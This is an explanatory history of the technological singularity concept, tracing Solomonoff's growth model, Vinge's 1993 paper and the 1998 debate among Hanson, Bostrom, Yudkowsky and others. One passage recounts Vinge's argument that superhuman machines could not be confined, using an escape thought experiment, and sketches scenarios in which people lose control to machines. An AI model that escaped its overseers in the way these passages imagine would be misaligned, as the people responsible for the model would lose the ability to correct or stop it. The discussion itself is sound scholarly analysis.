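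To put dates on the model, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the whole computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars then, but only about 100 million after forty years of prices halving roughly every four years. The model therefore starts in 2025, and with spending of ten million dollars a year (R = 0.1), it reaches infinity in about 2036. The calculation covers only hardware. He thought the real bottleneck was the general theory of problem solving, for which he allowed 1 to 50 years.

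He called infinity "a bit high" and took it as a sign that the equations would break down. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years instead. In the model, nearly all of this growth comes at the end. With R at 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double and passes a hundred times its original size only about six weeks before the model reaches infinity.

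### What the result depends on

Several assumptions produce this outcome:

- Machines with human ability in research already exist, and another one costs only its hardware, because copying what a trained machine has learned is cheap.
- A given amount of computing power is worth the same amount of research, whether it is in machines or in people.
- Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which computing gets cheaper, however many there already are.
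- Improvements don't get harder to find as computers get better.
- Spending continues at a steady rate, and nothing else, such as energy or factories, runs short.

The fourth assumption is Good's missing premise in another form. If improvements instead get harder in proportion to how far computing power per dollar has already risen, the second equation becomes (ln x)′ = A·C/x, or x′ = A·C. Computers and researchers still help each other grow, and x initially improves as fast as before, but long-run growth is only exponential. With R at 0.1, the community after eleven years is about 3.8 times its original size, whereas in Solomonoff's version it is infinite by then.

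Solomonoff recognised that the continued fall in the cost of computing was critical to his argument. The cost had fallen through the eras of vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he saw enough new technologies coming to continue the trend for a while. He admitted that expecting it to last beyond that was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

In an afterthought to the article, he argued that the model might even underestimate progress. Human scientists can share only limited information through speech, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in detail. Multiplying a machine's capacity by some number should therefore multiply its scientific output by a much larger number. Von Foerster and his colleagues had similarly argued that communication makes a larger population more effective. Neither argument shows that better cooperation would outweigh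 the growing difficulty of the problems.

Hutter calls a simpler version "Solomonoff's law" and quotes it from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In this version, computing speed doubles every two years of research. If the researchers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the whole series is over in four years. Hutter adds that this is strictly an explosion of speed. Researchers who think a thousand times faster get more work done, but they aren't necessarily more intelligent. Solomonoff's C likewise measures total research capacity, not how good the best mind is. Good's machines were supposed to become better designers, so the equations fit his argument only if more capacity also produces better minds.

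Solomonoff worried mainly about people. He compared the effect of a hundredfold larger scientific community to receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power and computers in one year. Good had written that an intelligence explosion would transform society in "an unimaginable way". Solomonoff thought intelligent machines might help people imagine it by explaining new technologies, and that people would be foolish to use any they could not understand. Better models and more computing power would also let people predict the effects of social decisions much better, though publishing a prediction could change the behaviour it described. He was less sure that people would use the predictions wisely.

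## Vinge's version, 1982–1993: minds smarter than human as the cause

Ulam had used the word "singularity" without giving a mechanism. Vernor Vinge applied it to the outcome of the mechanism described by Good and Solomonoff, who had not called that outcome a singularity. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, wrote science fiction for most of his life, and died on 20 March 2024, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. In his version, the break in history comes when technology produces minds that surpass human ones. These could be machines or people whose intelligence technology has raised.

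Vinge may have reached this position without knowing the earlier texts. In a 2001 *Locus* interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled looking for precursors when he wrote his 1993 paper and mentioned Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. In 2003 he told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's article. He didn't say when he first read either text, so he could also have picked up the word "singularity" from Ulam and forgotten where it came from.

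### The 1982 panel and the 1983 column

Vinge first used the term in 1982, at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. He told *Wired* (2012) that he was on a panel with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and several science fiction writers, including Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan. His remarks there are known from his own later recollections. In the *Locus* interview, he remembered arguing that if people ever built a machine with human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different. The creative impetus would no longer come from people, so the result would be "in some sense unknowable".

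The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Vinge met at the conference, agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Vinge recalled in Orban's interview that Moravec intended to "ride that curve" himself and expected the change to look smooth and clear to anyone taking part in it.

The term first appeared in print in its modern sense in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words by Vinge in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) presents it as the first use of the term in its modern sense, but that is true only of print.

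Vinge already identified the cause in the column. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was picturing the singularity at the black hole's centre, although the event horizon would have suited his point better.

Much of the idea came from a problem Vinge met as a fiction writer. He liked to extrapolate realistically from present technology, and he found that doing this honestly led to characters he couldn't write about. In the column he complained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. He had come close to the problem much earlier in "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), his first story to sell in the United States, about a chimpanzee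 whose intelligence is raised to a human level. He told Blaschke that the story ended by mentioning how radically such a technique might change things.

His novels get around the difficulty in various ways. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people reach a far-future Earth that the rest of humanity has left behind. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) divides the galaxy into zones where the laws of physics limit how intelligent anything can be, and Earth lies in one of the slower zones. These devices show how seriously he took the problem. But he had trouble because a novelist needs characters that readers can understand, which is evidence about the limits of fiction and little evidence about whether superhuman minds will ever exist.

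### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the full argument to a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version that winter. He began with four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
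- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between computers and their users may become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) still called the breadth of the research one of the strongest arguments that the singularity was likely. But the routes are not independent, because a halt in hardware improvement would set back all four. He acknowledged in 1993 that computers, networks and interfaces all rely on improving hardware, and in notes he added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003 he said that biology does too, indirectly.

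Vinge based his expectation of faster progress on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads and discard bad ideas without acting on them. Vinge thought this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. A machine that ran such simulations much faster would gain a similar advantage over people. It could also use that speed to create even more intelligent entities in even less time. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and Vinge quoted Good's paragraph in support.

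The comparison explains well why foresight beats trial and error, but it doesn't show that thinking a million times faster makes progress a million times faster. The quality of a simulation depends on the knowledge that goes into it, and people get much of that knowledge from telescope observations, drug trials and other slow work. Faster thought would speed up that work much less than it would speed up the simulation. Vinge also called the outcome an "exponential runaway", but he gave no equation and probably meant "exponential" in its everyday sense. If each improvement takes less time than the last, growth may well be faster than exponential.

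Vinge argued that if the singularity was possible, no one could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he reasoned, so a country that forbids one ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. Von Neumann had also dismissed bans in 1955, partly for similar reasons.

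This argument is hard to reconcile with another part of the same paper. Vinge argued, against Good, that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If so, whoever builds it first gains no lasting advantage, and a government that understood this would have no reason to race for it. The argument could still hold if nobody knows which advance will be the last safe one. Vinge did expect the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters". In that case, the problem comes from ignorance as much as from competition, and better warning signs might make restraint easier than he supposed.

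Vinge also doubted that people could keep superhuman machines under control. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had argued in 1986 that people could use such machines safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. To challenge confinement, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years of planning an escape would take about five minutes of the masters' time. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals.

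### Faster minds and different minds

The prisoner in this example has an ordinary human mind running very fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He guessed that such an entity would burn out after a few weeks of outside time. At a million to one, three weeks would be more than 57,000 years for the entity. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. Vinge said he couldn't describe it precisely, but he asked, as a comparison, whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

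Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence imagined the weak form, and that the strong form was a better guide to what would follow the singularity. Weak superhumanity is enough for his prison example and for most of his argument about faster simulation. But he needed strong superhumanity to argue that the future would be unknowable, because slower people could in principle follow a fast human mind's work by taking longer over it. His evidence for strong superhumanity was mainly the gap between people and animals.

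He used the same comparison to imagine how badly things might go. Human extinction was one possibility, but perhaps not the scariest. People treat animals in many ways, and a post-human world might find plenty of uses for minds of roughly human ability, as components of devices or of larger minds. Some of these minds might be so single-minded that a person like them in 1993 would have been put in a mental hospital.

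Vinge was troubled by even the best outcome, in which people became their own successors and lived as long as they liked. After a few thousand years, a mind that stayed the same size would resemble "a repeating tape loop", while one that kept growing would eventually have little fellow feeling with the person it had been. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, later posted on Kelly's website in *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), Vinge compared a personality to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which would leave a bathtub of water quite blue but add little visible colour to the Atlantic.

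Vinge also expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to communicate far faster than speech allows. He concluded that the new era would be too different to judge as simply good or evil, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds with slow connections between them. He thought some form of ethics would still apply.

### Raising human intelligence instead

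Vinge noted that people who talk about creating superhuman intelligence usually have an AI project in mind. He thought that improving networks and the connections between people and computers might be "a much easier road", and he called this approach intelligence amplification, or IA. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in people, so adding to a human mind ought to be easier than working out what one is and then building a machine that replicates it. He believed that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

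Vinge suggested projects for computer scientists. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and computers. Office networks could make a group of colleagues more capable than its members, with software that separated each person's expertise from their ego. The internet was developing faster than anything else on the list, and in the NASA version he wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else", a clause missing from the *Whole Earth Review* version.

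Vinge thought direct connections to the brain would be harder. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus, and he thought a link that slow might be feasible without hitting exactly the right neurons. A connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but would need an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes. He therefore proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains would develop with the connection already in place.

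In his 2003 notes to *Technological Singularity*, Vinge reported that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had since developed matches between computer-assisted players. He had also reread Good's 1965 article closely and found that Good had proposed such teams first. Good had also suggested that a partnership between people and machines might be a step toward the ultraintelligent machine.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would also prove clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in the change themselves, but he decided that he couldn't show this. Amplification could create "a rather sinister elite", and millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly. A machine designed from scratch might be more benign. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) credited a version of this objection to his friend Mike Gannis, who joked that if people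 were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

Vinge accepted the objection but still found intelligence amplification attractive, because it could help researchers keep up as events accelerated. He wanted to encourage public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and he wanted as many people as possible to benefit. By 2010 he had added that an abrupt jump in human intelligence would not be especially safe, but a gradual increase might be.

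His guess about which approach is easier has not held up well so far. As of December 2026, machine intelligence is far ahead of anything brain implants can do for a healthy person. But his definition of amplification was broad enough to include a person working with an AI model.

### The break with von Neumann

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in the 1993 paper, but wrote that von Neumann appeared to be "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". (The word "still", which the magazine version drops, makes von Neumann sound as if he was on the way to Vinge's own idea.) For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

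This is a fair reading of the sentence. In the *Locus* interview, Vinge granted that the future was unknowable in both his idea and von Neumann's. The two ideas differed in "the fundamental reason", which for Vinge was that technology creates something smarter than human.

Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this from *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the biologist Gunther Stent predicted an end to progress. The 1993 paper doesn't explain why people would fail to absorb the riches, but a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), suggests a reason. In it, Vinge cited "Edelson's Law", according to which the number of important insights that nobody has grows exponentially. Technology produces new data and possibilities faster than human minds can keep up, so people would own increasingly powerful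 technology but use a shrinking share of what it offered. Superhuman minds would be able to use the rest. According to Vinge, Stent himself had said that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset his forecast.

Vinge and von Neumann therefore disagree about the cause of the singularity as well as the definition of the word. Vinge told Orban in 2008 that if nobody creates or becomes anything smarter than human, progress too fast for people to understand probably won't happen. He may have been wrong. In Solomonoff's model, for instance, progress runs away because there are vastly more researchers, even if none is more intelligent than a good human scientist.

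### What would count as success or failure

Vinge listed in advance some symptoms that people should notice as the singularity approached:

- Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work. Truly productive work would belong to an ever smaller elite, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true.
- Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. When he began writing, new ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 it seemed more like eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.
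- Other creative people would meet the science fiction writers' problem. He had heard comic book writers wonder how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.
- The idea of the singularity would itself become a commonplace.

These are rather weak tests. Cheap computers and the internet could bring about all four without any superhuman mind being on the way.

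His sign of failure was more definite. If the singularity was not going to happen, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. He based this on a dispute over how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed, so computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, or if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle was right to doubt that machines could think, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing new hardware, and improvement would stall. People would have some very powerful devices and what would probably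 look like a golden age, but no smarter-than-human mind would ever emerge.

When he checked in 2010, computing still seemed to be on track with Moravec's hardware forecast. The fastest machines had reached petaflops, or a million billion calculations per second.

By then Vinge had decided that he had missed the strongest argument against the singularity. Even with enough hardware, he wrote in his 2003 notes, people might never organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-seriously proposed a law that the most software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to that limit, so if hardware grew exponentially, software would improve only linearly.

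In the 2007 talk, Vinge describes how this could look day to day. Ambitious software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Attempts at total automation fail on a large scale, as when a bug sends a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Customers stop wanting faster chips because nobody can use the extra speed, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of components on a chip) fails even though no physical barrier prevents further growth. Research on new materials then suffers for lack of better computers. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, asking plaintively where the singularity was.

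He particularly recommended watching how large software projects fared and whether engineers could apply biological methods to huge networks of parallel processors. The biological methods have turned out to matter a great deal. Today's leading AI models are artificial neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, which engineers train on many processors at once instead of programming line by line.

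### Vinge's dates and their record

The abstract of Vinge's 1993 paper begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge predicted that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He based the estimate largely on the trend in computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. Since a forecast of "thirty years from now" can move forward with the calendar, Vinge gave fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

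In the body of the paper, Vinge wrote that the creation of a superhuman intelligence would occur within thirty years. That period ended in March 2023, a year before he died, and nobody had created one by then, so the forecast failed. In the abstract he predicted only the "means" to create one, and the computers and training methods of 2023 may yet prove to have been sufficient.

Vinge was right that the singularity would not happen before 2005, and as of December 2026 his range of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. AI systems now outdo human specialists in some kinds of intellectual work, including parts of mathematics, but they don't yet surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which was how Vinge defined the threshold in 2007 and 2010. He never said how surprised he would be by a date outside his range, so a singularity after 2030 would count against his judgement without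 strictly refuting him.

Vinge stood by the range in 2003 and again in 2010, but he was less strict about it in conversation. In 1995, when Kelly offered him an imaginary trip through time, he chose to go fifty years ahead, to 2045, because the singularity would have happened by then if his ideas were true.

Vinge also changed the kind of claim he made over time. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computing professionals not to trust any "single grand projection" and presented the singularity as one of four scenarios. The others were a collapse of computing, a long stagnation of hardware and software, and a world in which computers let governments enforce the law everywhere. He repeatedly called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but added that it could be catastrophic too.

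### A singularity without infinity

In the 1995 interview, Kelly defined a singularity as the point where a mathematical function becomes infinite, and asked what this meant for culture. Vinge replied, without invoking infinity, that his vision was "very narrow". He said that if people ever make machines as smart as themselves, it is a small step to making smarter ones, and that ends the human era. He used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point.

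In the notes for both of his 2005 talks, Vinge said that nothing need become infinite. His USENIX talk placed the singularity in the scenario where hardware keeps growing exponentially, "at least long enough to create our post-human successors". Exponential growth has no special date of its own. In Vinge's version, one date is special because intelligence passes the human level then, at an ordinary height on the curve. His claim therefore doesn't need hyperbolic growth, and evidence against a finite-time singularity would not refute it.

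It also leaves open how sudden the change would be. In his 2003 notes Vinge described a "hard takeoff" as taking a few hundred hours and a "soft takeoff" as taking decades, perhaps more than a century. By 2005 he had shortened both. He hoped for a soft takeoff, because people would have time to plan and experiment. In his worst case, two countries race to build superhuman minds, decades' worth of espionage happens in the last few hours, and people surrender all control to machines with very destructive goals.

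Most of his friends found such speed unbelievable. Vinge didn't think it likely enough to predict, but he defended the idea by analogy in Orban's interview. He said other animals must have found even Stone Age hunters impossibly quick to adapt. He also recalled that the Slammer worm, a malicious program, had reached nearly every vulnerable computer worldwide within about twenty minutes. But the worm was a finished program spreading through a network, so its speed doesn't show that a mind could redesign itself nearly as fast.

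Vinge was less consistent about how much people could know in advance. In 1995 he called the future beyond the singularity "completely unknowable", but in his 2005 talks he called it only "intrinsically less knowable". In 2007 he said that it was as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm. In 2008 he told Orban that he believed more strongly than most in an event horizon that nobody can see past, and that a goldfish could not understand their interview. He then conceded that this might be a "moot point" if people became smarter along the way. Moravec had told him much the same thing in 1982.

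## The dispute over whether the future becomes unknowable, 1998–2003

Vinge's version claims both that minds smarter than human will make progress much faster and that people today can't foresee what follows, which he called "an opaque wall across the future" in *Technological Singularity*. Neither claim implies the other, since progress could speed up enormously in a direction everyone expected, and a superhuman mind could be baffling and still change very little.

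In September 1997, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was already distinguishing explosive change from the limit on prediction. He was replying to someone who had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997) pointed out that this definition makes whether a singularity happens depend on the observer. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even if computing power were growing explosively. He suggested calling the limit on prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosive change. He also thought the prediction-based definition gave people an excuse to close their minds, and noted that Eric Drexler had warned against it in an after-dinner speech.

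### The 1998 discussion

Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, found that arguments about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine one version properly. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone, as he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Each could write up to 1,500 words, according to his *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998).

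Thirteen people accepted the invitation to comment, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Max More, Hanson himself, the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the physicist Michael Nielsen, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 18. Good, Moravec and Stent were on the invitation list but sent nothing. Vinge answered each comment, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a loose movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The announcement in their magazine, Extropy Online, included a description of the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview".

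Bostrom's comment, on singularity and predictability, distinguished three things that people meant by the word:

- **Verticality:** a time when technology develops extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a time beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell which were part of Vinge's definition of the singularity. If the first two came true and the third did not, one could say either that no singularity had happened or that one had happened and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people didn't misunderstand each other.

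In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither point included verticality, which he called just a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He also agreed with another commentator, Peter McCluskey, that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion of something infinite. He liked McCluskey's alternative, "the transcendence", though it had religious overtones.

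### Hanson's economic objections

Hanson's comment began with a hypothetical engineer that makes itself 1% smarter, then does it again more quickly because it is smarter. This leads to an explosion only if the task stays equally hard, the premise Good had left out. Hanson gave reasons to doubt that premise. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers' productivity improves more slowly over time. Average IQ scores rose a great deal in the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips became harder to design as engineers became better at designing them.

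He also argued that a one-time gain in intelligence would produce only a one-time jump in output. An economy growing at 3% a year might suddenly double in size because thinking had become cheaper, then return to 3% growth. Growth would stay faster only if thinking kept getting cheaper.

These are good reasons not to take an explosion for granted. But the students and engineers in Hanson's examples could not redesign their own brains or copy themselves, so we can't tell from them how much difference that would make. Hanson accepted that it might make some difference, and he expected spurts of growth once people could upload their minds (run copies of them on computers), since workers would no longer take twenty years to grow up.

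In a post at the start of the open discussion, Hanson said the central disagreement was about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants could become unimaginable over a billion years, whereas Vinge thought this was likely within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson could find only one argument for Vinge's timing, the comparison with evolution, which he took to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that processors had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of economic growth.

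Hanson preserved fifteen of the posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested that computers might have been too small a part of the world's brainpower to matter yet. Once they were thousands or millions of times the human part, problem-solving might increase in proportion. Hanson replied that if computing power kept growing at its usual rate and came to dominate the economy, output might double every two years, or grow about 41% a year, but he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. By then the two sides were arguing over whether change would be extremely fast or almost immediate.

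Hanson presented his own theory of explosive growth in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which describes an economy with two modes. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience to consume limits investment, while in the fast mode only existing wealth limits it. He inferred from historical trends that the switch might come in about a century and a half, more than a hundred years after the end of Vinge's range.

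Hanson also challenged Yudkowsky's series of ever faster doublings, which Hutter later called "Solomonoff's law". He argued that if more research effort shortened the doubling time in this way, the growth of the chip industry over half a century should already have shortened it, and that no one would expect twice as many researchers next year to halve it. The same objection applies to Solomonoff's model, which makes the same assumption. Yudkowsky conceded that the series was not a plausible scenario. He had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and he expected improvements in the quality of thought, which the series left out, to matter more than speed.

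Vinge never really answered the economic arguments. When he restated his two points on 16 September, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". Hanson concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge wouldn't defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. This seems fair, though Vinge still held those opinions. In his 16 September message, he ranked the possible futures as if betting on them, though he called such betting foolish. He ranked a "very hard takeoff" first, followed by a future with no singularity because people would never learn to manage complicated software.

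### Insects, goldfish and people

Vinge had long compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Finney examined a similar comparison with insects. He wrote that insects probably understand nothing, so it is unclear what human limitation their failure to understand people would illustrate. But they have a working model of the world built into their instincts. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals. Its model is limited but correct about people, who are large animals that sometimes catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches benefit so much from humans that their models must be quite good. People might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to following their thoughts.

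The argument works, but it isn't very reassuring, because rough predictions can hold for years and then fail on the one occasion that matters most. A butterfly's instincts, for example, help it escape from a hand but are no use when a farmer ploughs up the meadow.

Hanson denied that minds form a single ladder on which each can't be understood by those below it. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Since people can, they should be able to grasp the general nature of a much more capable mind, at least if someone explained it. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made this point using computers. A machine with 16 megabytes of memory can hold more than one with 4 kilobytes, but both are computers, while a wristwatch is not. He saw no evidence that anything differs from people in the way a computer differs from a wristwatch.

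This is probably right about what people could understand in principle. In practice, a computer with 4 kilobytes can't run most of the larger machine's programs in any useful time, and an explanation that takes people a thousand years to follow doesn't help them forecast.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he increasingly found a more moderate view plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with an enormous amount of unconscious processing beneath it. Such a being would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word.

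Hanson also asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to speculate. Sandberg had complained that people were using "we cannot predict anything" to end discussions, just as believers use "the Will of God". Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating, and that in a soft takeoff speculating would be "a matter of life and death".

He agreed that somebody who became superhuman would see a "horizon", which recedes as one approaches it. He still preferred "singularity", partly because he doubted that this would be the same person afterwards. A child has grown from an embryo, he wrote in the discussion, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely moved its horizon.

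### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

The case for unknowability rests on the claim that to predict an agent, one must be at least as smart as it is. This claim appears in the article on the singularity on LessWrong, a website that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. It is nearly true for particular actions. A weak chess player who could foresee every move a champion would make could play those moves and be as good as the champion.

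But the same weak player can predict who will win. Under the Elo rating system, which estimates results from the difference between two players' ratings, someone rated 800 points below an opponent should score about one point in a hundred games. As the gap widens, the result becomes easier to predict even though the moves become harder to foresee. A difference in intelligence can affect the predictability of the future in the same way.

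Nielsen also argued that prediction doesn't require certainty. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but the election was not unpredictable, because the evidence made one result much more likely than the other. To call the future completely unpredictable is to say that no outcome deserves more confidence than any other. Nielsen thought this ridiculous, since relativity gives strong reason to think that no mind will ever send a signal faster than light. Computer scientists have also proved that no ordinary computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, however clever the programmer. Vinge had once suggested that any clearly stated and measurable human goal might be attainable after the singularity, but he accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions.

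Limits of this kind rule out some outcomes but leave a great many possible. Competition might narrow them further. Bostrom thought that if several independent superintelligences existed, economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour, though he suspected there might be only one. He was also fairly confident that a superintelligence would send out a wave of colonisation in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The likely reason is that matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose. But Nielsen remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and very intelligent machines may not want to expand into everything either.

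The best reply on Vinge's behalf is that we can forecast the result of a chess game because the rules define winning and the champion wants to win. If the champion secretly wants to lose, or to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern, great skill makes the usual forecast worse. Similarly, someone who doesn't know a superhuman mind's goals can expect it to achieve them but can't predict what it will achieve. Even knowing the goals may not be enough if several such minds want incompatible things, since the result of a game between two champions is hard to predict.

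Bostrom answered with what he called the track hypothesis. On this view, people will create or become the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values, and its technology will let it shape the world to fit those values. Each plausible set of values therefore defines a state that the world would move towards and stay in. To forecast the far future, one would ask who is likely to build the first superintelligence and what they will want. Even then, it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter would produce, say, the most pleasure, or to imagine what life in that world would be like.

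The hypothesis depends on the builders giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom said that only "a serious mistake" would produce anything else, such as a machine whose sole purpose is to turn the universe into park benches, and he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. But someone could build one by accident while trying to build a different machine. If such mistakes are easy to make, the forecast fails in the cases that matter most.

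The world may also be too complicated for any mind to see far ahead. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher quoted in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, observes that uncertainty grows quickly as a forecast extends further into the future. This would limit a superhuman mind's advantage, but it wouldn't help people predict the outcome. Knowing a machine's goals is less useful if the machine itself can't tell where its plans will lead.

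Bostrom's most damaging objection was that the strong claim leaves nobody a reason to try to make the world after the singularity go well. If nobody can know anything about that world, present actions might as easily make it worse. Vinge's own advice contradicts the strong claim, since he recommended intelligence amplification and hoped for a soft takeoff. The milder claim, that progress would be less understandable than before, survives all of these objections, but it drops the idea that an opaque wall hides the future.

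### From a forecast to a project

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what they were discussing. Hanson wanted to judge Vinge's concept specifically, to avoid one "that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky (1998) answered that Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it, and that his own question was about "Earth's Singularity". In an exchange that Hanson (1998) posted the same day, Yudkowsky called Vinge's version correct but said that it needed a specific model, with assumptions people could challenge, before anyone could debate it.

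He also intended to bring about the singularity. In his comment he wrote that his T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", and added that "that's not a prediction; that's a target date". On the mailing list he estimated that, with as much computing power as a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

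Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with all this and said that knowing his bias should make him careful. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge pointed out that many of the most successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

In 2000 Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. That March *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, published a letter from him, which he later reposted (Yudkowsky 2001). He was replying to a columnist who had defined the singularity by the rushing pace of change. Yudkowsky objected that people were confusing Vinge's idea with any graph that went to infinity, such as the hyperbolic curve for world population, which has nothing to do with smarter minds. The real meaning, he wrote, was that minds smarter than human would arise and that people's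 predictions would fail because of it. His wording makes smarter minds the cause of the singularity and the failure of prediction one of their consequences. He was right that people were confusing the two ideas, but he mistakenly credited Vinge with the first use of the term, which Ulam had used earlier.

The Institute's own definition went further. *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a blog post that repeats its wording, begins by calling the singularity "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". This sentence keeps the cause Vinge gave but leaves out speed, dates and prediction. It also settles Bostrom's question about what the word means. Under this definition, a single smarter-than-human machine would be the singularity even if progress stayed slow and everyone could predict what would happen.

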